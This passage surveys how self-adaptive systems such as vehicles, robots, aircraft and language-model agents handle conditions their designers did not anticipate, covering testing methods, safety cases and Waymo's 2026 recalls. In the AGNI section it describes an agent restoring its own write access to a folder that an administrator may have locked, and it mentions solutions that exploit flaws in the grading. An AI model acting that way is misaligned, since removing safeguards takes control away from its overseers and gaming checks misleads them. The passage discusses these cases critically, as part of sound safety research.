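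These are large improvements in a difficult task, but they do not measure how well the system handles unanticipated conditions. The same team had already tested a thruster fault, a sail and a simulated pull between boats in 2023, so the designers knew these kinds of hazard, although their strength and timing may have been new to the controller. The comparison with manual control also does not separate the benefit of adaptation from that of automation, since any good autopilot might hold position better than a person with a remote control. Aurora's account does not include a comparison with a fixed autopilot or the number of runs. In a stronger test, an independent group would choose the hazards after the designers had finished, including some that do not act through the thrusters.

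### What each guarantee assumes about the unknown

Each of these methods depends on a different assumption about conditions that nobody has seen. Wet ice violates most of these assumptions for the delivery vehicle.

| Method | What it limits | What must be true of the unknown condition | On wet ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | The parameters and, by proof, the error | The loop is stable at the parameter limit, even with the unmodelled dynamics | The proof assumes that the machine can carry out every command, but the tyres cannot |
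| L1 adaptive control | The deviation from the intended path | The disturbance acts like the controller's own commands, which are strong enough to cancel it | The brakes cannot make up for the lost grip |
| Limited authority | The change that adaptation can make to the fixed controller | The fixed controller stays stable over the whole permitted range | A higher gain adds no braking force |
| Barrier filter with a margin | The loss of safety margin in each step | The model's errors stay below a known maximum | Errors exceed any maximum based on snow |
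| LBA-CBF | The loss of safety margin in each step | The filter keeps a model at least as pessimistic as reality, and a safe command exists | It works only with a model at 0.08 or below, and only if the vehicle can still stop |

The managing system can detect some violations while it runs. A parameter that stays at its limit, a filter that finds no permitted command, and a bank of models in which even the best predicts badly all suggest that conditions are outside what the designers allowed for. Each can trigger a fallback if the system is still in the recoverable set. A limit that is too loose gives no such warning. If the designers of the Rohrs controller had set the limit on k_y at −20, the loop would have become unstable before the parameter reached that limit.

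## Creating new responses while the system runs

The adaptive controllers in the DARPA trials changed parameters in a control law that engineers had already written. Other systems produce a new plan, a new model of the machine or a new control law after conditions change. This might let a system handle conditions that changing parameters cannot, but the system then relies on a response that no engineer has tested. Many of these systems therefore check a new response before using it, usually by calculation with a model that may itself be wrong in the new conditions.

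### Replanning with SAVE

Researchers mainly at the University of York presented SAVE, a method that starts from the written ODD, in April 2026. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an uncrewed ship among crewed vessels. The example ODD has three attributes: the density of each of two types of vessel (none, low or high) and the shortest time to a collision (short or long). Each combination of values is a situation, which gives 18 situations.

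Before release, engineers test controllers and record how often each situation leads to another or to a failure. These frequencies define a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next situation depends only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of a failure within a given number of steps. During operation, SAVE updates the frequencies from what the ship observes and repeats the calculation. If the result breaks a requirement, SAVE finds the situation whose chance of failure exceeds the limit by the most, blocks it and recalculates. It repeats this until the requirements hold or it has blocked a set maximum number of situations.

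Suppose that at each step on an ordinary road, the delivery vehicle has a 10% chance of reaching a slippery stretch. There it has a 5% chance of a collision, and otherwise it returns to the ordinary road. The chance of a collision within 50 steps is about 20%. SAVE blocks the slippery stretch by deleting every exit from it, so a vehicle that reaches it stays there forever without colliding, and the calculated chance of a collision falls to zero.

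On a real road, this result holds only if the vehicle can stop on the slippery stretch without hitting anything. For the ship, blocking a situation corresponds to a crash stop, an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision. SAVE therefore makes a new decision about when to use a response that designers had already provided.

Vázquez and colleagues tested SAVE on 20 variants in which the ship broke at least one of two requirements. SAVE met both requirements in 14 of them by blocking up to four situations, whereas a fixed controller failed in all 20. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the test was much easier than a truly unanticipated condition would be. They created the variants by randomly changing the transition probabilities, so listed situations followed one another at new frequencies, but no unlisted situation appeared. They had also identified both kinds of failure in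 advance.

The requirements were also very loose. Over the next 50 situations, the chance of having too little time to avoid a collision had to stay below 0.99, and the chance of a near-collision below 0.95. If the risk is the same in every situation, the second limit allows a near-collision in 5.8% of them, because 1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ is about 0.95. The published table shows only whether the ship met the limits, not how much risk remained. The 14 successes are evidence that the algorithm can find a plan that satisfies its model, but only weak evidence that a ship would be safe.

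### Identifying a new model in flight

SAVE changes the probabilities in a model but not the list of situations. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tried to give an aircraft more freedom by letting it work out its own aerodynamics in flight. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2021) explain in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* that the aircraft may start with a model that is little more than a guess, which it then repeatedly replaces with a better one.

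An onboard program fits equations for the aerodynamic forces and moments, using a pool of candidate terms built from quantities such as the aircraft's motion and control surface positions. The program ranks the terms by how much each explains that the others don't, and keeps those that improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It can therefore change the form of the equations, which the controller in the Rohrs counterexample could not do. But designers still choose the pool, and the equations can't include a cause that no sensor measures.

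The main controller uses the latest model to cancel unwanted motion, while an L1 adaptive controller compensates for the remaining errors. Replacing the model can itself destabilise the aircraft, even if each version would be stable on its own. Suppose that a switch can multiply the Lyapunov function V, which measures the distance from the target state, by up to μ, and that V then decays at a rate λ. To be sure that V shrinks overall, the program must wait longer than

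ln μ / λ

between switches. If a switch can double V and the decay rate is 1 per second, the wait is about 0.7 seconds.

The aircraft also needs informative data, as Åström advised after the Rohrs counterexample. Learn-to-Fly therefore adds small oscillations to the control-surface commands, in a pattern that lets the program separate each surface's effect. A good controller works against this because it removes disturbances. In simulation, Snyder and colleagues found that removing too much of the disturbance made a model harder to identify.

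NASA then flew the system on an uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft. A safety pilot with a remote control took off, flew through various conditions, including stalls, and switched on the autonomous mode, in which the aircraft flew back and forth between two waypoints. Snyder and colleagues report that the flights validated the control and learning scheme. The flights are useful evidence that identification and redesign can work together on a real aircraft, but the pilot handled the take-offs, landings and stalls. A damaged aircraft would have to begin learning at an unplanned moment, perhaps when it was too low to recover from mistakes.

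### Recovering from damage

According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026), a damaged robot has two main ways to recover. It can build a new model of its own body (self-modelling), or it can skip modelling the damage and search for behaviour that still works. For the second method, engineers might simulate many ways of walking and store the best ones. A robot with a broken leg could then try these until it found one that worked.

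A stored repertoire saves time because the robot doesn't have to work out how to walk from scratch. But the method often relies on the damaged robot still resembling the simulated one. Self-modelling can handle larger changes but needs more data.

Avtges and colleagues reduced this need for data with a self-modelling method called LEAP. They used soft actuators, which are plastic cylinders with a lattice of links that extend or contract when a motor twists them. They listed 54 ways to damage an actuator by cutting or melting links and assumed that it stops working after more than three of these, which leaves about 26,000 combinations. They trained neural networks to predict the forces and torques on an actuator from its shape, using roughly six hours of data, mostly from actuators with no damage or one cut.

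LEAP then selects 30 representative damage states. After new damage, it finds the weighted sum of the predictions for these states that best matches fresh measurements. This takes 37 seconds for one actuator: 30 to collect data, 5 to process them and 2 to calculate the weights. Across the tested positions of a single cut, the average error in the predicted forces and torques fell by 87%.

The researchers also built a robot wrist from six of these actuators and used it as a touch sensor. It guided a robot arm along a curved surface and kept contact for 85% of the path. After they burned one actuator and cut another, the wrist soon lost contact with the surface and failed before the end of the path. With LEAP, the damaged wrist again kept contact for an average of 85% of the path over three trials.

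The recovery was fast and happened on a real machine, though there were only three trials. The wrist also adapted to actuators that the researchers had cut and then glued, although the training data contained no repairs. LEAP can do this because many kinds of damage make part of the lattice stiffer or softer, so a mixture of known cases can imitate a new one. While it adapts, LEAP needs an independent measurement of force or a known weight to lift, and a robot alone in a collapsed building might have neither.

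### Learning triggered by surprise

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, needs no list of damage types. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will sense and what reward it will receive. The system compares the next 15 predicted steps with what happens. If the prediction error for the sensor values or the reward moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, training starts again. The robot keeps operating while the world model learns from the new data and the controller trains mainly on the world model's predictions. Training stops when the reward, the prediction errors and several internal measures have settled.

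| Machine and change | Runs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker, one joint at half its gear ratio | 10 | Under 2 minutes for most measures, with occasional trips afterwards |
| Simulated four-legged robot, one leg limited to a third of its speed | 9, plus a failed run | About 4 minutes on average to walk steadily |
| Model car, moved from simulation to a real track | 1 shown | About 8 minutes to drive steadily, and over half an hour to reach simulation-like rewards |
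| The same car with socks on its rear wheels | 1 shown | About 8 minutes |

In the failed run, the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt. The model car had trained for 10 million steps in simulation, but on the real track it drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed before its behaviour stabilised.

The test with socks is the closest of these to the delivery vehicle's wet ice. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The average error in the predicted sensor values hardly changed, because only the rate of turning was clearly wrong and averaging it with the other values hid the error. The humanoid monitor described earlier checks each channel separately for this reason. The car had to slip before it learned the response a designer would have chosen, which was to drive more slowly.

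Domberg and Schildbach discard data from before the change because the car might learn from it to take slippery corners too fast. The car may therefore lose skills it needs when the surface improves. They say the main safety problem is that a reinforcement learning system has to make a mistake several times before it learns not to repeat it.

Even this system works with a fixed set of sensor values. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, proposes a robot that can also add new features and categories after checking that they help. For example, a robot that recognises objects by shape and weight might discover that colour works better. In Su's experiments, adding features raised recognition accuracy from 42% to 85%. This addresses the gap in monitored variables if a sensor already records the missing variable.

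### Language models as planners

A large language model, trained on text from many sources, may contain relevant knowledge that no designer put into the system. For example, it might connect a burst water main with ice. Whether this knowledge leads to a new response depends on what the rest of the system allows the model to do.

In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues compare two designs. One uses a language model for the analysis and planning steps of a MAPE-K loop. In the other, the model runs the whole loop as an agent and decides when to read the system's status, look up past actions or make a change. They find the first design easier to control and explain, and the second more flexible but less predictable. In both, the model can only choose actions that the designers defined.

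Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested POLARIS on a simulated website. A language model could add or remove servers, up to a total of three, and change how often the site returned optional content. Separate fixed rules handled emergencies. A second language model reviewed past decisions and could rewrite the first one's instructions and thresholds, so the system could change parts of its own managing system.

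The table compares POLARIS, using different language models, with two earlier planners that rely on mathematical models. Utility is the simulator's overall score.

| Planner | Late responses | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2% | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with GPT-OSS | 5.4% | 5,406 |
| CobRA (mathematical model) | 3.3% | 5,378 |
| PLA (mathematical model) | 0.6% | 5,306 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 6.0% | 5,294 |
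| POLARIS with Gemini Pro | 4.9% | 5,093 |

Two of the four versions of POLARIS scored below both earlier planners, and all four had more late responses, although Pandey and colleagues conclude that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. Its advantage is that designers need to do less mathematical modelling. In a version that automatically supplied predictions and past data to the model, removing the fixed emergency rules raised the share of late responses from 5.7% to 12.0%.

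Some systems let the language model write new specifications or controllers. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a planner for robot swarms that writes a new formal specification when a new type of task appears. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), Arya, Mora and colleagues have language models write whole controllers as ordered lists of rules.

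In the main test, a robot on a grid has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. On each new map, the system first checks whether its current rules meet the requirements, then tries others from its library. If none work, a language model writes new ones. A model checker calculates the worst case and shows the language model where its rules fail. One early draft had a 19% worst-case chance of avoiding the obstacle before reaching the first goal, against a required 70%, because a rule allowed moves that could slip into the obstacle's path. The language model excluded all such moves, which fixed the rule for every map.

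With Claude Haiku 5.5, a fairly small model, the finished rules met the requirements on about 90% of new maps, many of them larger than any in training. The best alternative, reinforcement learning, reached 77% on random maps and 60% on maps with a common layout. The language model's first drafts, without feedback or repair, reached 76% and 43%. The checker therefore contributed much of the success. On a version of the game Pac-Man, all 13 of the system's attempts to write new rules for longer games failed.

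### Checking a proposal before execution

The simplest checks look only at the form of a plan. Kara and colleagues skip an adaptation if the software cannot read the model's answer, and ignore actions that would break the managed system's constraints. Skipping adaptations or actions is safe only where doing nothing is safe, and these checks still let through bad plans in the correct format. In one of their sample prompts, a robot is heading north towards a nearby obstacle, and the way east is clear. The sample answer, to slow down and keep going north, is correctly formatted and uses only permitted actions.

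POLARIS adds a prediction of an action's effects and a check against fixed limits, such as the maximum number of servers. For search-and-rescue drones, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025) proposes separate programs that check whether plans contradict the available evidence or break operating rules. Such checks are necessary because language models can propose unstable actions when their instructions leave out important context, as *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025) warns. Instructions are likely to leave out such context when the condition was not anticipated.

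Model checking is the strictest of these methods. If Arya and colleagues' system accepts a set of rules, the rules meet the requirements, however the language model came up with them. But the proof holds only if the map and the chance of slipping are correct. It no longer applies if the robot slips more often than modeled, just as the delivery vehicle's recoverable set for snow fails on wet ice. The requirements also have to be strict enough for the setting. A 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on each part of the route is a reasonable target for a benchmark, but it is too low for a robot on a street.

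### The risk and cost of exploring

To correct a wrong model, the system needs data from the new condition, and it often has to act to get them. This exploration can cause the accident that the system is meant to prevent. If the delivery vehicle needs 20 attempts to learn how to brake on ice and each has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the new response causes an accident less than 1% of the time would take about 300 attempts without one, more than the vehicle can make during one icy delivery.

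A system can test new responses in simulation without causing harm. POLARIS predicts the effect of an action in about 12 milliseconds. But a simulator built before conditions changed doesn't account for the new conditions any more than the rest of the design does, and the model car crashed after 10 million simulated steps. Simulation is most useful for rejecting responses that fail even under the original assumptions. A barrier filter can also block dangerous trials if its model is still accurate.

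Small, reversible tests can supply real data at lower risk, though a test that is too gentle may reveal nothing. Suppose the delivery vehicle had no friction sensor. Braking at 0.5 metres per second squared requires a friction coefficient of only 0.05, so the tyres would grip on both snow and wet ice. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared would distinguish the two, because the tyres would slip on ice but not on snow. Since this test can make the tyres slip, the vehicle should do it at low speed. At 2 metres per second, it can still stop on wet ice within 2.6 metres.

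A person can approve a response before the system tries it, or take over during the trial, as the safety pilot could in the Learn-to-Fly tests. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a language model's explanations could help people supervise its decisions. But the person has to judge an untried plan, perhaps using the same misleading sensor data as the system. If a whole fleet meets the new condition at once, requests for human help can form a queue, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

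The steps described above take time. The table shows how far the delivery vehicle would travel at 10 metres per second during some of them. The tasks and computers differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of one action (POLARIS) | 0.012 seconds | 0.1 m |
| Verify a stored set of rules (Arya and colleagues) | 2.7 seconds | 27 m |
| Make a decision with a language model (POLARIS) | 7.6 seconds | 76 m |
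| Adapt to a damaged actuator (LEAP) | 37 seconds | 370 m |
| Relearn driving with less grip (Domberg and Schildbach) | about 8 minutes | 5 km |
| Write and check a new set of rules (Arya and colleagues) | 13 minutes | 8 km |

The vehicle needs 64 metres to stop on wet ice, and it would travel further than that before a language model had made one decision. A new response therefore cannot replace the fallback. The vehicle has to slow or stop before it works out what to do, and an aircraft needs a controller that keeps it flying while it learns.

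Storing successful responses reduces the work needed the next time. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) proposes that a robot save each method it learns, so it doesn't have to consult a language model again for a similar task. In tests on three mixed sequences of maps, Arya and colleagues' system could handle about 85% of the maps with rules already in its library. It still verified the rules on every map, a sensible precaution because a response that worked on one icy street may fail on a steeper one.

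How much exploration is acceptable also depends on whether help is available. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If a joint fails, the inspection robot only needs to learn to move well enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could damage the robot or the equipment around it. The rover may have to keep experimenting despite the risk of further damage, because nobody can come to repair it.

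## Testing the system, arguing its safety and learning from the field

To test a system in a condition that its designers have not thought of, engineers can have someone outside the design team choose the condition and keep it secret until the design is complete. This tests novelty detection, fallback and adaptation together, whereas most of the experiments described so far tested only one of them. The results can serve as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After release, the system also encounters conditions that neither designers nor testers chose.

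### Withheld conditions

Suppose testers prepare wet ice on a closed track and let the delivery vehicle drive onto it at 10 metres per second, with a dummy obstacle 30 metres ahead. They tell the designers nothing beforehand, because even a hint about road surfaces would prompt the designers to recheck their friction modes. The testers decide in advance that the vehicle passes if it stops before the obstacle, whether or not it recognises the ice.

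The vehicle fails, and the designers add a fourth mode for wet ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.08 and a much lower speed. The vehicle will now probably pass on the same track, but wet ice has become a listed condition, so the second test shows only that the repair works for wet ice. If the vehicle picks the nearest mode, it will treat a surface with a coefficient of 0.17 as snow (0.25), which is slightly closer than wet ice, and allow 20 metres for a stop that takes 30.

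A withheld condition can lose its value as a test even if the designers never learn what it was. Suppose they submit ten versions of the software, each of which would pass 80% of all such conditions, though different versions fail on different ones. The testers run every version on the same 20 conditions and report only the scores. On average, the best of the ten will pass about 18.5 of the 20, or 93%, and only luck lifts its score above 80%. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, it overstates how well the vehicle copes with new conditions.

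Each condition is therefore a full test only the first time it is used. By the rule of three, a system that passes 20 fresh conditions could still fail in about 15% of other conditions chosen in the same way. Lowering that limit to 1% requires passing about 300. Few companies could set up 300 new conditions physically. They can generate that many in simulation, but only from factors the simulator includes.

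The meaning of a test result depends on who chooses the conditions. A tester who knows the design can look for its weakest assumptions and will find more failures per test, but the failure rate in those tests doesn't show how often the vehicle will fail on its trips or in new conditions. A tester who draws conditions at random from another company's operating records can estimate how often failures would occur, but only for conditions already recorded. Designers are poorly placed to do either job. In the boat trials on the Charles River, for example, the team used kinds of disturbance it had in mind when it built the controller.

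DARPA separated the two roles in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty), which began in 2019. Some teams built agents, while others devised changes and kept them secret. An agent might play many rounds of Monopoly before the evaluators changed the rules or the board without telling it. They scored how reliably it detected the change and how well it played afterwards. This is a sound way to test how agents handle novelty, but a board game has few of the hidden factors that cause trouble on a road.

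### AGNI and the assumptions behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, automated the work of a tester who knows the design. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), tests software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. Each task has an instruction, an environment (the files, programs and permissions on the computer) and a grading program that checks the outcome. AGNI changes only the environment, and the agent has to detect the change itself.

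A language model first attempts the original task several times. AGNI examines these runs and lists the assumptions that the successful ones relied on but that are not in the instruction, such as that the agent can write to a certain folder. It then designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions. The change may affect what the agent can observe, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds.

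AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails and a revised one succeeds. The language model must also solve the task at least once by adapting to the change rather than by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

The same procedure would work for the delivery vehicle. Its successful stops depend on a friction coefficient of at least 0.25, full braking force, a sensor that measures the road under the wheels, and an obstacle that isn't moving towards it. Testers could violate each of these conditions in turn, including those that no designer wrote down.

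Singh and colleagues built 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three existing collections. Seven language models attempted every task five times. The table shows the models' average success rates.

| Task collection | Pairs | Original environment | Changed environment | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 |
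| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 |

Success in the original environment was a poor guide to success after a change. On the original Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% and Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7%. After changes to the environment, GPT-5.4-mini solved 61.9% and Kimi-2.6 solved 74.7%, so a company choosing between them by their original scores would have picked the one that adapted less well.

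The researchers also ran a third version, in which the instruction described the change but gave no advice on how to handle it. The share of the lost performance that this recovers is

recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told).

The recovery averaged 72% across the models. This measure is useful for any self-adaptive system because it separates a failure to identify the new condition from a failure to respond to it. Suppose the delivery vehicle stops safely in 98% of runs on listed surfaces, in 40% on ice that was withheld from the list, and in 75% on that ice when testers supply the correct friction coefficient. Supplying the coefficient recovers 35 of the 58 percentage points lost, or 60%. Even a perfect detector would leave the other 40% of the loss, which only a better response could remove.

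Noticing that something has changed is not the same as working out what it is. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs on the Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of runs, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. (Another language model, based on GPT-5.5, classified the runs, so these figures are less certain than the success rates.)

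### What happens when designers train on novelty

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that did not overlap with the test tasks. In one variant, they paired original tasks with changed versions of them. In another, the model also had to label the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks |
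|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Pairs of original and changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same pairs, with a label for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training made the model more capable but widened the gap between original and changed tasks from 29 to 46 percentage points. Training on changed environments clearly helped. However, the training and test tasks came from the same collection, and the same program devised the changes to both, so the test tasks were new examples of a familiar kind of change. On TB-Lite, a separate collection, training on pairs raised success after a change from only 2.7% to 5.0%. TB-Lite's tasks are harder, which may account for part of the difference, but this result would also be expected if much of the improvement was specific to the type of change.

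AGNI measures whether an agent completes its task, but safety sometimes requires leaving the task unfinished. In one of the paper's examples, a folder that the agent needs has become read-only, and the agent could adapt by restoring its own write access. That is a good solution if the restriction was an accident, but if an administrator locked the folder to protect it, the agent has removed a safeguard. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that completing a task can involve harmful actions or break operating rules. A safety version of the test would need to include some changes after which the agent should stop and ask.

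The tests also leave out the hardest conditions, because AGNI discards any change that GPT-5.5 could not overcome in its sample of attempts. The results are good evidence that success in familiar conditions overstates how well an agent adapts but, as Singh and colleagues say, do not establish that even the best agents adapt reliably in open-ended use.

### Safety cases for the four types of adaptation

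A safety case is usually structured as a tree. The top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. Every claim refers to a defined use in a defined environment, so the argument covers an unanticipated condition only if its claims are broad enough to include it.

Engineers traditionally finish the safety case before release, but a self-adaptive system changes its behaviour later, so part of the case may have to change too. In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) set out what the case must show for each of the four types of adaptation that they later used in their hazard analysis.

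| Type | What the case must show before release | What the system must add while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-interference | Adaptation cannot affect safety-critical functions | Nothing |
| I: static assurance | The system uses only predefined options, each is safe throughout the operational domain, and changing between them is safe | Nothing |
| II: constrained assurance | The system uses only predefined options, each is safe under stated conditions, and changing between them is safe | Evidence that the stated conditions hold now, and that the system can safely handle a violation or that one is very unlikely |
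| III: dynamic assurance | Adaptation is reasonably safe on the evidence available, the run-time checks are suitable, and the system rejects options that fail them and responds to warning signs | The results of the checks on each new option, and current data on the warning signs |

Diemert and Weber illustrate all four types with a water heater. Its controller sets the heating power from the temperature error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Each has a gain, and the managing system adjusts the gains so that the water reaches a higher target temperature within 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds.

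In the Type 0 version, a separate safety monitor measures the temperature of the outflow and closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds if the water is too hot. The safety case has to show that the monitor is reliable and that adaptation can't interfere with it. It doesn't have to show anything about the gains, so this is the strongest of the four arguments when unknown conditions affect the rest of the heater. The argument fails if the condition affects the monitor, for instance if limescale on the temperature sensor makes it respond too slowly. It also fails if the safety requirement is wrong for the actual use. Water well below 90 °C can scald, so someone who connects this heater to a shower could be hurt even if the monitor works as designed.

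The Type I heater has ten sets of gains. Before release, engineers show by analysis and simulation that all ten are safe for every flow and temperature in the operational domain. The number of options may even be infinite if the proof covers the whole range, so an adaptive controller with bounded parameters could be Type I. A learning algorithm may choose among the options, since a poor choice would reduce performance but not safety.

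The argument depends on where the domain ends. In an example with invented numbers, a heater running at 20 kilowatts warms water flowing at 0.1 litres per second by about 48 °C. If debris in the supply pipe halves the flow, to a rate no simulation included, the same power warms the water by about 96 °C. The controller then has to reduce the power faster than was assumed in any of the ten proofs.

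A Type II heater accepts tighter limits on its operating conditions to perform better. It starts with cautious gains that suit a wide range of water supplies. One alternative has very high gains but is safe only for fast-flowing water below 2 °C. The managing system measures the supply for a long period and switches to it only when statistics show with high confidence that the water is consistently that cold and fast. It then records the new limits in the safety case, along with the measurements that justify them.

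These measurements become out of date if a plumber connects the heater to a warmer supply the next day, so the system must also detect the violation and handle it safely. Diemert and Weber require each Type II adaptation to tighten the limits further. Read strictly, this means a Type II adaptation cannot return a heater to its cautious gains when the water warms in spring, so some other mechanism has to do so.

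The delivery vehicle is a Type II system, and wet ice would make its safety case unsound. The argument for braking as on snow requires evidence that the road is covered in snow. On ice, Bayes' rule makes snow look almost certain, and the managing system could record that result as evidence. A Type II safety case therefore also needs the result of an absolute test of fit, such as the chi-squared test.

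In the Type III version, a neural network sets the heating power, and the managing system can change the network's weights and structure. Nobody can check all possible networks before release, so the managing system runs each candidate through simulated scenarios, adopts it only if it passes, and stores the results. It also tracks warning signs, called safety performance indicators, such as the time the outflow spends within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller.

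Both checks can miss an unanticipated condition. The simulator may leave out the same factor as the rest of the design. The indicator catches a slow drift towards the limit, but the hazard takes only two seconds, so after a sudden change the water could overheat long before the indicator reached 60 seconds.

Diemert and Weber call their work a concept paper and say that one simple example is not enough to validate the scheme. They also say they would probably recommend the separate safety monitor for a real heater. The four types still help designers identify exactly which claim an unknown condition would invalidate. Designers can also try to move a system to a safer type. If the delivery vehicle had an independent monitor that kept its speed low enough to stop on any plausible surface, the choice of braking mode would no longer be critical to stopping in time.

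### Safety cases that a system updates itself

Diemert and Weber describe several designs that make the safety case part of the managing system. In ENTRUST, engineers leave parts of the argument open before release, and the managing system fills them in with evidence from models that it checks during operation. Its developers tried it on an underwater vehicle and a stock-trading system. AC-ROS attaches a measuring function to each piece of evidence in the safety case. If the results no longer support the top claim, the system selects a response from a predefined list. Researchers demonstrated AC-ROS on a small four-wheeled vehicle.

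This helps when evidence goes out of date. But the measuring functions cover only the factors in the tree. They would miss the radio node that somebody moved to another room, and the safety case would still appear valid. People still have to add new claims when they learn from failures in the field that the argument has a gap.

### Waymo's floods in 2026

There is an unusually detailed public record of such failures in Waymo's driverless taxis. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where they may drive. Waymo writes the reports itself, and they don't include its internal list of operating conditions, so readers have to infer from the cars' behavior whether a condition was on the list.

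NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads and covers 3,791 vehicles. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 kilometres per hour). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The detector worked, and flooding was therefore almost certainly a listed condition, but the response was wrong. Slowing down is a good first reaction to most unfamiliar surfaces, but it doesn't protect a car that then drives into deep water.

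That same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. In effect, it had narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) because it could not yet correct the cars' response to flooding.

Narrowing the domain works only if the company can tell where the domain ends. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a register entry based on press reports, one Waymo blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. and had not resumed it by 3 p.m. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its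 fleet.

This condition was also listed, since Waymo was preparing for it. But the spring restriction covered faster roads, and these cars got into trouble on city streets. Either the company did not predict which streets would flood or it withdrew the cars too late, and the published accounts do not show which. Pausing the service was a sensible fallback for the fleet, but it came too late for the cars already in the water.

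### Closed freeway lanes, in June and again in November

The June recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned roadworks and covered 3,871 vehicles. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

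According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a conflict between two responses, each of which may be reasonable by itself. Neither cause requires a condition that nobody had thought of, because the software was supposed to recognise roadworks and weigh them against other dangers.

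Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, 29 days after the San Francisco incidents, and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so staff could give more remote help to a car that had entered a construction zone.

Such a repair is hard to confirm. The 13 entries happened on only three days, so they amount to about three independent events in 38 days. If the repair had no effect and events continued at that rate, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing none in a two-week trial. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 38 days without an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. These estimates are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the period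 and the amount of roadworks varies.

In November, Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Cars had entered closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these incidents.

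California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. At the end of November, its cars were still off freeways and it had no permanent remedy.

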